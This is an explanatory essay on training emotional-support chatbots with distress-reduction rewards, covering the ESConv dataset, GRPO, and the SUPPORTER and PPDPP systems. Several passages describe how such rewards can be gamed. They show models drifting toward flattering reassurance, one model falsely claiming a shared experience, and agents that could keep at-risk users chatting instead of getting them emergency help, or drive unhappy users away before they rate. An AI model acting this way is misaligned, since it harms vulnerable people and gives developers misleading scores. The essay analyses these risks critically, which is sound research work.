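# Rewarding reduced distress in emotional-support dialogue, and the risk of dependence

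## What emotional-support dialogue systems are trained to do

An emotional-support dialogue system is a chatbot meant to ease the distress of people who are upset and help them with whatever caused it. The person who brings the problem is called the seeker, and the person or program that answers is called the supporter. Developers increasingly train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program produces replies, receives scores for them and shifts toward the kind of reply that scored well. One obvious thing to score is whether the seeker feels better. A distress-reduction reward is a training signal that rises when the seeker's reported or inferred distress falls.

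Suppose someone seeking support writes that her employer has cut her hours again, that she lies awake most nights and that she no longer sees the point. One reply might tell her that anyone would feel worn down by this, that she is stronger than she thinks and that things will get better. Another might ask what she means by not seeing the point. The designers of a training reward have to decide which reply should score higher.

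If the score measures how she feels a minute later, the first reply probably scores higher, because it is kind and the question makes her look at something unpleasant. But it passes over a remark that could be about a bad job or about suicide, and the supporter cannot know which without asking. Most good support contains some validation, such as telling her that her feelings are understandable. Telling her that things will pick up, however, is premature reassurance if no one has explored the problem or the risk. The right order may also vary between seekers. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who needs reassurance first, then understanding, and only then practical guidance, and it criticizes existing methods for typically scoring every turn of a conversation by the same fixed rubric.

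### The task and its standard dataset

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) define the task in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. A seeker has a negative emotion, an intensity for that emotion (on a scale from 1 to 5, for example) and an underlying problem, none of which the supporter knows beforehand. Support counts as effective if the intensity is lower at the end of the conversation. In the same sentence, they restate this criterion "more concretely" as identifying the problem, comforting the seeker and providing solutions or suggestions. Support can easily meet one criterion without the other, since a seeker may leave calmer with the problem unaddressed, or leave with a sound plan but feel no better. The first criterion has the practical advantage of yielding a number that can be used for training.

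To give models examples of the task, Liu and colleagues collected ESConv, 1,053 English conversations between crowdworkers, averaging 29.8 utterances and about 23 minutes. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training tutorial. In filtering the final corpus, Liu and colleagues favored conversations after which the person seeking support reported less distress. They wanted to model the support that friends, peers or relatives give, and explicitly not professional counseling, though the most common problem seekers brought was ongoing depression, at 29.1% of conversations.

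A conversation in this framework has three stages: exploration, comforting and action. Before writing each message, the supporter chose a support strategy for it from a list of eight.

| Support strategy | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker put the problem into words | 20.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does something outside the other labels | 18.1% |
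| Affirmation and reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without telling the seeker what to do | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Tells of a similar experience or a shared emotion | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Information | Gives facts, opinions or resources, or answers questions | 6.1% |
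| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |

Supporters asked most of their questions early and made more suggestions later, as the tutorial had taught them. Reassurance, however, made up a fairly constant share of messages throughout, and the most common sequence of three strategies was a question, then reassurance, then another question. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a student is frustrated because the pandemic has closed the school. The supporter asks why the student is frustrated, then commends the student for having to deal with it, and later suggests talking to a parent or a close friend. The student's anxiety falls from 5 to 2. Because the conversations mix exploring and comforting, a model trained on them has to learn when reassurance comes too soon without a clear rule to follow.

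The stages come from counselor training. Hill's (2009) textbook *Helping Skills* sets out a three-stage model of exploration, insight and action, in which insight means helping the seeker reach a deeper self-understanding. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because they thought reinterpreting another person's behavior and feelings was difficult and risky for supporters without much experience. They also dropped what Hill calls challenging, or pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the seeker does not notice or does not want to change, because they judged it too difficult for an average person. An earlier volume edited by Hill (2001), also titled *Helping skills*, has chapters on challenge, interpretation and self-disclosure as skills in the insight stage. Of these, only self-disclosure has its own label in ESConv, where its purpose is to express empathy.

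This was a sensible precaution for crowdworkers who had taken one tutorial. But it also removed the most direct ways for a supporter to tell a seeker that she may be wrong about something, and developers went on using the dataset to train software. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a system that combines retrieval of past dialogues with reinforcement learning, uses 910 ESConv conversations for its reward model, retrieval collection and training prompts. Meanwhile, the sixth edition of Hill's textbook, *Helping Skills Facilitating Exploration, Insight, and Action*, has replaced the model's stages with goals that a helper can pursue in a more flexible order, and insight is still one of them.

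### Copying supporters, or scoring replies

Liu and colleagues trained their own models by imitation. They cut the conversations into pieces of five utterances and adjusted two small pretrained chatbots so that, given the first four, the model assigned a high probability to what the human supporter wrote next. In one variant, the model first predicted a strategy label and then wrote a message to fit it. In 100 conversations, human testers preferred this variant to the same chatbot without ESConv training by 73 to 20. They preferred it to a version that picked strategies at random by 56 to 36.

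By imitating the supporters, the model learned their habits along with their skills. In a sample conversation that Liu and colleagues offer as evidence of more supportive replies, a seeker is worn out by a friend who drinks around the clock, and wonders about breaking off contact for a while. The model answers, "I think it's a great idea!", and adds that it would do the same. It later claims, falsely, to have been in the same situation. The seeker ends by saying that she feels better, so the conversation was very likely a success by the criterion of reduced distress. Breaking off contact may have been the right decision, but the model endorsed it after asking only two questions.

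Imitation rewards a model only for resembling the reply that one crowdworker wrote, even though many other replies would have been as good and some better. In *COMPEER*, a reinforcement-learning system for emotional support, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the shallow reasoning of earlier support models to this next-utterance objective and to thin training data. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own replies. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that imitation teaches a specific response, whereas training on feedback teaches what a better response looks like and which responses to avoid.

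Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn when to run the heater. Its policy is the rule that turns the current temperature into a decision, on or off. Its reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. In a support system the policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, or strictly into a probability for each possible reply. The reward is a number that says how good the result was. An episode is one complete run, from a starting situation to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that run:

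$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

The length of the episode can determine which of the two replies earns more reward. Suppose the soothing reply lowers the seeker's distress by 1 point at once and has no later effect, while the question changes nothing at first but leads to a drop of 2 points three turns later. If the episode is a single reply, the soothing reply scores 1 and the question scores 0. If the episode is the whole conversation and $\gamma = 1$, the soothing reply still scores 1 but the question scores 2. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the later drop shrinks to $2 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.69$, so the soothing reply scores higher again. Lambert notes that the usual setup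 for language models treats one prompt and one reply as the complete episode, though developers can model several turns as a longer one. A developer who keeps the usual setup therefore needs a scorer that can predict the later benefit of a good question.

Most of the support systems discussed here use a particular training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older and widely used algorithm trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without it. For each conversation so far, the policy writes a group of $G$ different replies (a number this time, and no longer the return). A scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of reply $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by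 the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

If four replies to the same message receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A scorer that slightly but consistently favors soothing replies can therefore push the policy about as hard as one that strongly favors them, at least in groups where little else separates the replies.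 The advantages also depend on which replies are in the group. If all four reassure and none asks anything, the best one still gets a positive advantage, and asking gets no reward because the policy never tried it.

GRPO suits emotional support because a request for support often has several valid answers, and ranking replies within a group does not require a single correct one. *Empathy-R1* (2025), which trains a model to write long replies to people seeking mental health support, adopts GRPO for this reason. Wang and colleagues likewise compare replies to the same conversation history. *EmoLLM* (2026) instead compares whole conversations that began from the same context. It sums the rewards for each turn, adds a weighted emotional reward for the whole conversation, and computes advantages over the group. A good early question can therefore be credited for what follows it.

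When a developer trains a model on a reward instead of imitation, its replies are no longer tied to things people actually said to one another. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for the real aim, and that hard optimization can increase the reward at the expense of that aim. In *COMPEER* the damage was mild and easy to spot. The model's replies grew more repetitive late in training, so Wang and colleagues reduced the reward for repetitive ones. A drift toward pleasant agreement would be harder to notice because the people seeking support would like it.

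### Dependence, attachment and frequent use

An episode that ends with the conversation does not capture what happens to the seeker afterward. Emotional dependence can develop in that time, meaning reliance on the agent for comfort that is both hard to reduce and comes at the expense of relationships, coping or obligations. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, criticizes researchers for treating trust, reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence as degrees of the same thing, and reserves "dependence" for cases with evidence of impaired control or harm to the person's functioning. The paper is a single-author review of 51 publications with no second coder, but the distinction does not rely on any count.

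Frequent use alone does not show dependence. Two people may each talk to a chatbot for half an hour every evening, but one readily skips it when a friend comes round, while the other puts the friend off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the general point that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central place in how a person manages emotions.

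Attachment is harder to distinguish from dependence. *AI in Psychotherapy*, following the psychiatrist John Bowlby (1969), defines attachment as a bond in which a person seeks closeness to another, feels distress on separation and safety in the other's presence, and uses the other as a secure base for exploration. Someone can be attached to a chatbot in this sense and still sleep, work and see friends. If the chatbot works as a secure base, the attachment even encourages the person to explore. However, distress on separation also appears in descriptions of dependence. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) list five signs: difficulty in cutting down, distress when the system is unavailable, continued use despite perceived harm, growing reliance on it for emotional stability, and a preference for it over talking with people.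 They offer this as a non-clinical description with no threshold for a disorder. Distress at losing access is the weakest of these signs by itself, because a fond and well-regulated user may feel it too. Loss of control and the displacement of other people distinguish dependence from attachment.

A reward for reduced distress does not measure dependence. If a seeker returns every night and leaves calmer, each conversation receives a high reward, whether the habit is harmless or has begun taking time away from her friends. Whether training on such a reward makes dependence more common is a separate empirical question.

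### Where the reward comes from

A developer who wants to reward relief needs a measure of how the seeker feels, which can come from three sources. The most direct is the seeker's own rating. Seekers can report the intensity of their distress before and after the conversation, as they did in ESConv, or score individual messages along the way. This is the only source that involves the person whose distress is being measured, but it requires a real person for every score.

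The second is inference from the text, in which a classifier or a judge model (a language model that scores a reply or a conversation) estimates the seeker's state or the emotional quality of the reply. This takes little enough compute to score every reply in every GRPO group, but it can end up measuring something other than relief. *DELTA* (2026), a counseling system that also takes in signals other than text, rewards a reply for its emotional compatibility with the client's current state. A reply can fit a despairing message very well without easing the despair.

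The third source is a simulated user, a language model that plays the seeker during training and has a simulated emotional state that improves or worsens in response to the supporter's replies. Developers can use thousands of whole conversations as training episodes without exposing anyone in distress to a half-trained system. However, the measured drop in distress is simulated, and how well it matches what a person would feel depends on how the designers made the simulated mood respond to comfort and questions.

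## Asking users to rate their own distress

Before each conversation in ESConv, Liu and colleagues asked the seeker to name her problem and her main emotion, and to rate the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, with 5 the most intense. After every two new messages from the supporter, she gave one to five stars for whether they had helped her feel better. After the conversation, she rated the emotion's intensity again and scored the supporter's empathy and relevance.

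The mean intensity of seekers' self-rated distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, a drop of 1.90 on a scale that spans four points. Seekers gave four or five stars in 80.5% of their 6,213 helpfulness ratings, and the average rating rose from 4.03 in the first phase of the conversation to 4.44 in the last. Liu and colleagues take the drop in intensity to show that the support worked.

A developer could base a reward for reducing distress on either measure. The drop in intensity is a single number for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which messages caused it. The star ratings are frequent enough to reward individual messages, but the seeker rates a good question before it has had time to help.

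The first rating also may not always refer to current distress. In 75.2% of conversations the seeker described a current problem, and in the rest she drew on an earlier experience. Someone who recalls a breakup from years ago may first rate how bad she felt then, and after the conversation rate how she feels now. The difference would look like relief even if the conversation didn't help.

### How ESConv selected for success

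Liu and colleagues collected 2,472 conversations. They dropped those that the seeker had not finished and those with fewer than 16 utterances, which left 1,342. An automatic program then applied these thresholds, and 1,053 conversations passed:

| Measure | Source | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the seeker's intensity rating | Seeker | At least 1 point |
| Supporter's empathy | Seeker | At least 3 out of 5 |
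| Relevance of the supporter's messages | Seeker | At least 4 out of 5 |
| Average length of the supporter's messages | Word count | At least 8 |
| Average length of the seeker's messages | Word count | At least 6 |

According to the paper's appendix, a conversation had to meet the last criterion and at least three of the first four. (A footnote in the main text gives the rule as two out of three, but the rest of the procedure fits the appendix.) If the seeker had skipped the final survey, her last two star ratings both had to be above 4. The corpus has since grown to 1,300 conversations, according to its repository, CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021).

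To choose the thresholds, Liu and colleagues asked three trained annotators to judge whether each of 100 conversations gave effective support, then compared those judgments with the program's. Agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.576, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A slightly stricter rule raised agreement to 0.590, but they rejected it because it would have discarded many more conversations.

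The average fall is hard to interpret because the filter selected partly for conversations that showed a fall. The two means probably describe the 1,053 conversations that passed. If so, and if the 289 finished conversations that failed showed no change on average, the mean fall across all 1,342 would be about 1.49. If all the conversations Liu and colleagues discarded showed no change on average, the mean across all 2,472 would be about 0.81. Nobody knows how those other seekers felt, but 1.90 is probably too high for a typical conversation on the platform.

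A one-point fall was not strictly required, so 130 conversations passed without one. Liu and colleagues checked these by hand and found that most of the seekers had read the scale backwards, giving high numbers for feeling good. They revised the intensity ratings in 92% of the 130, based on the seekers' written comments and star ratings. Their explanation is plausible, because someone who gives five stars and then reports more distress has probably misread something. But the check would have missed any seeker who read the scale backwards and left feeling worse, because her ratings would have shown an improvement.

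A filter like this is reasonable for imitation, since a developer wants the model to copy good examples. But the filtered corpus alone can't show what makes support succeed. Supporters in the retained conversations often used reassurance. If they used it just as often in the rejected conversations, then reassurance did not distinguish success from failure, and an analysis of only the successes would miss this. A reward model (a model trained to predict the score a reply deserves) therefore needs the rejected conversations too. If it learns only from conversations that passed, it may give high scores to whatever is common in ESConv, including early reassurance, whether or not it helps.

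### The part of the fall that needs no support

People tend to ask for support when they feel worse than usual, so their next distress rating will probably be closer to their usual level. This is regression to the mean, and it happens whenever ratings vary for temporary reasons, such as a bad night, an argument that morning or a careless tap on 5 instead of 4.

If ratings have the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread on both occasions, and the two ratings of an untreated person have correlation $\rho$, then the best linear prediction of the second rating from a first rating $x$ is

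$$\hat{y}(x) = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

Suppose the population mean is 3 and the correlation is 0.5, both invented values. With ESConv's starting score of 4.04, the expected second score is $3 + 0.5 \times 1.04 = 3.52$. So 0.52 points of the 1.90-point fall, or about 27%, would occur without any support.

The result depends heavily on the invented values. The expected fall is 0.21 points with a correlation of 0.8 and 0.83 points with a correlation of 0.2. A person's mood may not change much by itself during a conversation as short as ESConv's, which would make a higher correlation more likely. If the seekers' usual distress level was already around 4, there would be no regression to the mean. To estimate the real figure, someone would have to ask similar people to rate themselves twice with no conversation in between, and ESConv has no such group.

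Regression matters for training as well as evaluation. GRPO compares several replies to the same conversation, but a real seeker can receive only one of them, so the developer has to compare her rating with those of people who started elsewhere on the scale. Under the invented values, a seeker who goes from 5 to 4 ends where she would be expected to without support, while one who goes from 3 to 2 ends a full point lower than expected. Rewarding the raw difference gives both conversations 1 point. If the developer instead rewards the gap between the expected and actual second rating, $\hat{y}(x) - y$, the first conversation earns 0 and the second earns 1. Without an adjustment like this, part of the reward depends on how upset the seekers were at the start.

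### What a single number measures

Therapists have long used a similar rating, the Subjective Units of Distress Scale, which Wolpe and Lazarus introduced in 1966. Patients rate their anxiety from 0, for absolute calm, to 100, for the worst anxiety they have felt or can imagine. Therapists use the ratings to decide how quickly to expose patients to things they fear, and often treat a 50% drop as a sign that a patient has got used to one of them.

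The evidence for the validity of the Subjective Units of Distress Scale is weaker than this use suggests. *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale* (Mattera and Zaboski, 2025) reviews the main validation studies. In one study of 61 patients at a trauma clinic, the ratings correlated at only 0.31 with a questionnaire on current anxiety and 0.28 with one on depression. The original researchers counted both correlations as evidence that the scale measures what it should. They also counted a correlation of 0.21 with lasting, trait-like anxiety as evidence that the scale measures something different from trait anxiety, because 0.21 was not statistically significant. Mattera and Zaboski point out that 0.21 and 0.28 are hardly different. More encouragingly, ratings in the same study at the end of the first, second and third sessions correlated at 0.32, 0.51 and 0.61 with a measure of the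 patient's overall change.

Mattera and Zaboski mainly object that nobody has defined what the number measures. The original instructions ask about anxiety, but the scale's inventors also encouraged therapists to use it for guilt and rejection. Some therapists ask about distress now, and others ask about its peak during an exercise. A seeker who goes from frightened to hopeless might give the same number twice, and one who goes from angry to numb might give a lower number and earn the agent a reward. Their critique is theoretical, with no new data, but the problem applies directly to ESConv, where seekers could choose among seven emotions and rated whichever they chose on the same intensity scale.

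They also argue that a single item is better for tracking changes in one person's distress than for comparing people. That is a reason to use the before-and-after difference rather than the final score alone, since two equally distressed people may give different ratings. But with only one item, there are no other answers to average out a careless one. This is one reason clinicians prefer questionnaires with several items and ask whether a change is larger than measurement error.

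### Politeness, payment and the relief of telling someone

ESConv's seekers were paid crowdworkers rating a person who had just spent over 20 minutes being kind to them. The star question also mentioned feeling better, which hints that a high rating would be welcome. Each of these is a reason to rate generously, but Liu and colleagues did not vary any of them, so how much these factors contributed to the 80.5% is unknown.

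Surveys of unpaid users offer indirect evidence. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, analyzed surveys from 85,877 people who had texted Crisis Text Line, a US service with trained volunteer counselors. While 86.5% said the conversation was helpful, only 27.6% said they felt less depressed. Part of the gap arises because nearly a quarter skipped the question about depression. Among those who answered it, about 36% said they felt less depressed. Politeness could explain some of the remaining gap, but a conversation can also help someone without making them less depressed by the time it ends. The choice of question therefore matters a lot to a developer. If a conversation earns a reward whenever the user calls it helpful, the great majority of rated conversations will earn one, and the reward will do little to distinguish good conversations from ordinary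 ones.

Among the factors Gould and colleagues examined, the texter's belief that the counselor was genuinely concerned had the strongest association with every outcome. Of the texters who strongly agreed that the counselor was concerned, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. Feeling cared about may be what helps, but grateful people may also give high marks on every question and annoyed people low ones. The survey cannot separate these two explanations, and a policy trained on such ratings could raise its score by sounding more concerned without helping more.

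A seeker may also feel better simply because she has told someone about her problem. If so, almost any attentive reply would earn the reward, and the reward would differ little between a good listener and a good problem-solver. Measuring this effect would require a control condition in which people describe their problem but get no real support.

The most relevant research is on repeated self-ratings, and its results are mixed. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, a review, describes "initial elevation", in which people tend to report stronger negative states at first than later, for no apparent reason. Shrout and colleagues found small to medium effects in four studies, and Anvari and colleagues found a strong version among several thousand college students. However, *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no systematic rise or fall over a week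 of frequent ratings. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, a study of people who repeatedly reported suicidal thoughts, also found no drift in the momentary ratings, although scores on a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts fell from 16.40 to 15.05 over the study. These studies ran for days and did not involve a supportive conversation, so they show only that a second rating can be lower than the first without such a conversation, though often it isn't.

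### People who leave without answering

Crowdworkers have a reason to fill in the final survey, but most users of real services do not fill it in. Gould and colleagues analyzed 85,877 texters, 22.5% of the 380,850 eligible people who contacted the service that year. For an overlapping period at the same service, Gallo, Pisani and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic-Based Methods for Understanding Survey Response Vs Non-Response*, report a response rate of 15–19%, depending on the question. *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline* reports that 848 of 4,047 callers (20.9%) responded on a line where peers support people after psychedelic drug use. MacDonald, who writes a blog on crisis work, says about 20% of visitors to a crisis chat completed surveys both before and after.

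Most eligible texters did not answer Crisis Text Line's survey, so the share who found the conversation helpful could fall anywhere in a wide range. The 74,289 people who said it was helpful were 19.5% of all eligible texters. The true figure would be 19.5% if every nonrespondent had found it unhelpful, and 97% if every nonrespondent had found it helpful. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone is not enough to determine where the true figure lies between them. Gould and colleagues reweighted the respondents to resemble all texters, using 237 variables such as message counts and word sequences, and the respondents' measured characteristics barely changed. This gives some reassurance that respondents were similar to texters overall on those variables, but among people who looked alike on all 237, those who felt better may still have been more willing to answer.

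A Quebec service provides a rough check on users' ratings, because its counselors recorded an impression of every conversation. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 82.6% of the 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed, while counselors thought the user felt better in only 56.1% of 4,573 conversations. Counselors' caution could explain the whole gap, since they were unsure about another 34.1% of conversations and thought the user felt better in 85% of the rest. The gap is therefore not proof that satisfied users are more likely to answer surveys.

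Some ratings are missing by design. Crisis Text Line doesn't survey people for whom it has called emergency services, and Gould and colleagues had no surveys from conversations of fewer than 10 messages. An agent trained on ratings collected this way would get no score for getting emergency help to a person in danger, but could get a good score for keeping that person in a comforting conversation. It could also raise its average by driving dissatisfied users away early, before they give a rating.

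### Collecting ratings fit for a reward

The best argument for having a comparison group is that most of these errors affect it too. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) studied a Dutch suicide-prevention chat service. They measured visitors before and after conversations in which counselors used their usual method. They then trained the same counselors in motivational interviewing, a style that helps people work through mixed feelings about change, and measured new visitors in the same way. Visitors' suicidal thoughts and related risk factors improved under both methods, and the estimated difference between the methods was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30). If the researchers had studied only the second group, its improvement would have looked like evidence for the new training. Because everyone in the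 study received some support, it remains unclear whether both methods worked or the visitors would have improved anyway.

A developer choosing between two policies can randomly assign seekers to them. Regression to the mean, politeness and the relief of telling someone should then affect both groups about equally on average, unless one policy elicits more politeness. To claim that the agent itself reduces distress, the developer also needs a comparison group of people who rate themselves twice without talking to it, or who only write their problem down. Janssen and colleagues note that this is hard to do in a crisis service because withholding support from suicidal people is unethical. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that measured outcomes after the contact had ended, only one of them a randomized trial. A system for everyday distress could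 run such a comparison more easily, provided that anyone at risk gets human help at once.

The scale should label its numbers with words and specify the moment being rated. The chat service that MacDonald describes labels its five points from "I'm doing okay" to "Extremely upset", which makes the scale harder to read backwards. In *Remote crisis intervention and suicide risk management in COVID-19 frontline healthcare workers*, helpline callers were asked at the start and end of the contact how much emotional distress they felt "right now", from 0 to 10. When a rating contradicts what the seeker wrote, the platform can ask her to confirm it. It should do this for surprising improvements as well as declines, or it will repeat ESConv's one-sided correction.

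Someone other than the agent should collect the rating. Lifeline Australia used automated questions before and after each conversation in the text-message pilot described in *Evaluation of Outcomes for Help Seekers Accessing a Pilot SMS-Based Crisis Intervention*. If the agent asks for the rating itself, training can reward it for wording or timing the question to get a better rating, and the help seeker has to give the rating directly to the agent. A separate page, with a promise that the agent will not see the answer, removes some of the pressure of rating the agent directly. The page could also include a request for permission to collect a follow-up rating, which would show whether any relief had disappeared by the next day.

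The developer should keep a record of every conversation, even those the seeker abandoned, including the first rating, when the seeker left, and whether the agent or a human had referred her elsewhere. The developer can then compare two policies on how many seekers leave without giving a final rating, as well as on how the rest feel, and can recalculate the average change in distress with missing ratings counted as no change. If one policy does better only when those who left are excluded, its advantage may come from losing the seekers it failed to help.

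## Inferring from the text whether the user feels better

Most users never answer a survey. GRPO also requires a score for each reply it compares, but a real seeker can rate only one. Developers therefore estimate how the seeker feels from the text, using either a classifier that labels the emotion in a message or a judge model that answers a question about the conversation. Researchers still use both methods. Early examples are SUPPORTER and PPDPP, two systems from 2023.

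### SUPPORTER: rewarding positive language

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, built SUPPORTER on a small version of the chatbot BlenderBot and trained it on ESConv. Before writing a reply, the model chooses twice among internal components called experts. Some experts predict the seeker's present and next emotions, and others predict keywords that would fit the conversation. Reinforcement learning trains the model to choose experts that lead to high-scoring replies.

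The score relies on an existing emotion classifier that labels 66% of texts correctly. Write $f(x)$ for the level of positive emotion that it finds in a message $x$. The conversation-level reward compares the new reply $y$ with each message $c_t$ that the seeker has written so far:

$$r_{\text{conv}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{M}\right)\,[f(y) - f(c_t)]$$

Here $T$ is the current turn and $M$, the maximum number of turns, is 10. A reply gets a higher reward if it sounds more positive than the seeker's messages so far. The sum gains a term at each turn, so an equally positive reply gets a higher reward later in the conversation. A reply that scores 0.5 above every message from the seeker gets about 0.49 at turn 1 and 2.17 at turn 5. Zhou and colleagues wanted this progression because they thought a supporter should mostly empathize at first and encourage later.

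The turn-level reward compares the reply with the seeker's next message, $c_{\text{next}}$:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{M}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\bigl|f(y) - f(c_{\text{next}})\bigr|\right)$$

The reward is highest when the reply and the seeker's next message are equally positive. If the seeker's next message scores 0.2 for positivity, then at turn 2 a reply that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.43, while a reply that scores 0.3 gets 0.94. This discourages the model from being much more cheerful than the seeker. Zhou and colleagues say that the match should become closer toward the end of the conversation, but the first cosine in their formula falls to zero at turn 10, which removes the incentive to match.

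Neither reward measures whether the model's reply helped. The seeker's messages come from recorded conversations, so her next message responds to the human supporter's reply, not the model's. In both formulas, the policy can change only $f(y)$, the positivity of its own words.

A policy could therefore raise the conversation-level reward by answering every message with "Come on!" Zhou and colleagues use this example themselves, and warn that seekers may resent such a reply while they are still describing something painful. To prevent it, they added two coherence rewards of the form

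$$r_{\text{coh}} = p \cdot e^{\,N/K - 1}$$

where $p$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply belongs with the neighboring text, $K$ is the number of keywords in the reply, and $N$ is the number of those keywords that are linked to keywords in the neighboring text. The keyword factor ranges from about 0.37, when none are linked, to 1, when all are. One coherence reward uses the conversation so far, with a classifier that is 85% accurate, and the other uses the seeker's next message, with a classifier that is 77% accurate. To train these classifiers, Zhou and colleagues paired real replies with their contexts and random utterances with the wrong ones. The classifiers should therefore be good at catching a reply from some other conversation, but a reply on the right topic in the wrong tone might still pass.

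The total reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{conv}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{turn}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{coh, context}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{coh, next}}$$

Zhou and colleagues tried only 0.1 and 1.0 for each weight. They chose 1.0 for the two comparisons with the seeker's next message and 0.1 for the other two.

On ESConv, SUPPORTER scored 0.743 on the conversation-level measure, compared with 0.658 for the next best model, MoEL. On the turn-level measure it scored 0.409, barely ahead of the next best at 0.402. SUPPORTER was trained with these measures as rewards, so the results mainly show that the optimization worked. A model can also score well on the conversation-level measure with generic replies. MoEL came second, although Zhou and colleagues found that it often repeated lines such as "I am glad I could help you", which the classifier rates as very positive whether or not the model has helped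 anyone.

SUPPORTER scored 0.681 for coherence with the conversation so far, lower than the 0.710 of a BlenderBot model trained by imitation. Zhou and colleagues consider this an acceptable result of moving away from negative topics. Removing the coherence rewards lowered coherence to 0.652 and also lowered the conversation-level positivity score, from 0.743 to 0.707. The coherence rewards therefore helped on both measures, but removing them did not produce the excessive cheerfulness they were meant to prevent.

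Three crowdworkers also talked to the models while acting out 100 situations. They found SUPPORTER more supportive than the imitation-trained model in 59.2% of comparisons and less supportive in 34.1%. This is better evidence than the automatic scores, but the crowdworkers were acting, so they had no real distress for the models to relieve.

### PPDPP: asking a judge model for a verdict

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) scores the seeker's state instead of the supporter's cheerfulness. Its system, PPDPP, trains only the planner, a fairly small language model called RoBERTa. At each turn, the planner picks one of ESConv's eight support strategies. ChatGPT, playing a therapist, then writes a reply that follows the strategy, and ChatGPT, playing a patient, answers it.

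A third copy of ChatGPT acts as the judge. It is given the conversation, asked whether the patient's issue has been solved, and must choose one of four answers: the patient feels worse (−1), the patient feels the same (−0.5), the patient feels better (0.5), or the issue has been solved (1). Deng and colleagues sample the answer ten times and average the scores. If the average reaches 0.5, the conversation ends as a success and the planner receives the average as its reward. Otherwise the planner receives −0.1 and the conversation continues, up to eight turns. If the conversation reaches the eighth turn without success, the final reward is the average at that turn.

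The paper gives two versions of the stopping rule. According to the main text, a conversation succeeds if the average is at least the threshold, but the appendix requires the average to be above it. The difference matters because ten verdicts of "feels better" average exactly 0.5:

| Ten sampled verdicts | Average | Success if above 0.5 | Success if at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "better" | 0.50 | No | Yes |
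| 9 "better", 1 "solved" | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 "better", 1 "same" | 0.40 | No | No |
| 6 "solved", 4 "same" | 0.40 | No | No |

Under the more lenient rule, the judge can answer "No, but the Patient feels better" ten times in a row and still end the conversation as a success, without ever finding that the issue has been solved. The stricter rule changes little in practice, since one "solved" verdict alongside nine "better" verdicts is enough to pass.

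The penalty for each unfinished turn also favors quick relief. Ignoring the discount factor of 0.999, a conversation that ends at turn 2 with an average of 0.6 receives a reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while one that reaches the same average at turn 5 receives only 0.2. The planner cannot recover the lost reward by going on to solve the problem, because the conversation stops as soon as the patient seems better. For example, the seeker whose hours had been cut said she no longer saw the point. If she answers a kind reply with "Thanks, I needed to hear that", the judge may well classify her as feeling better. Training then counts the conversation as a success, even if no one has asked what she meant by not seeing the point.

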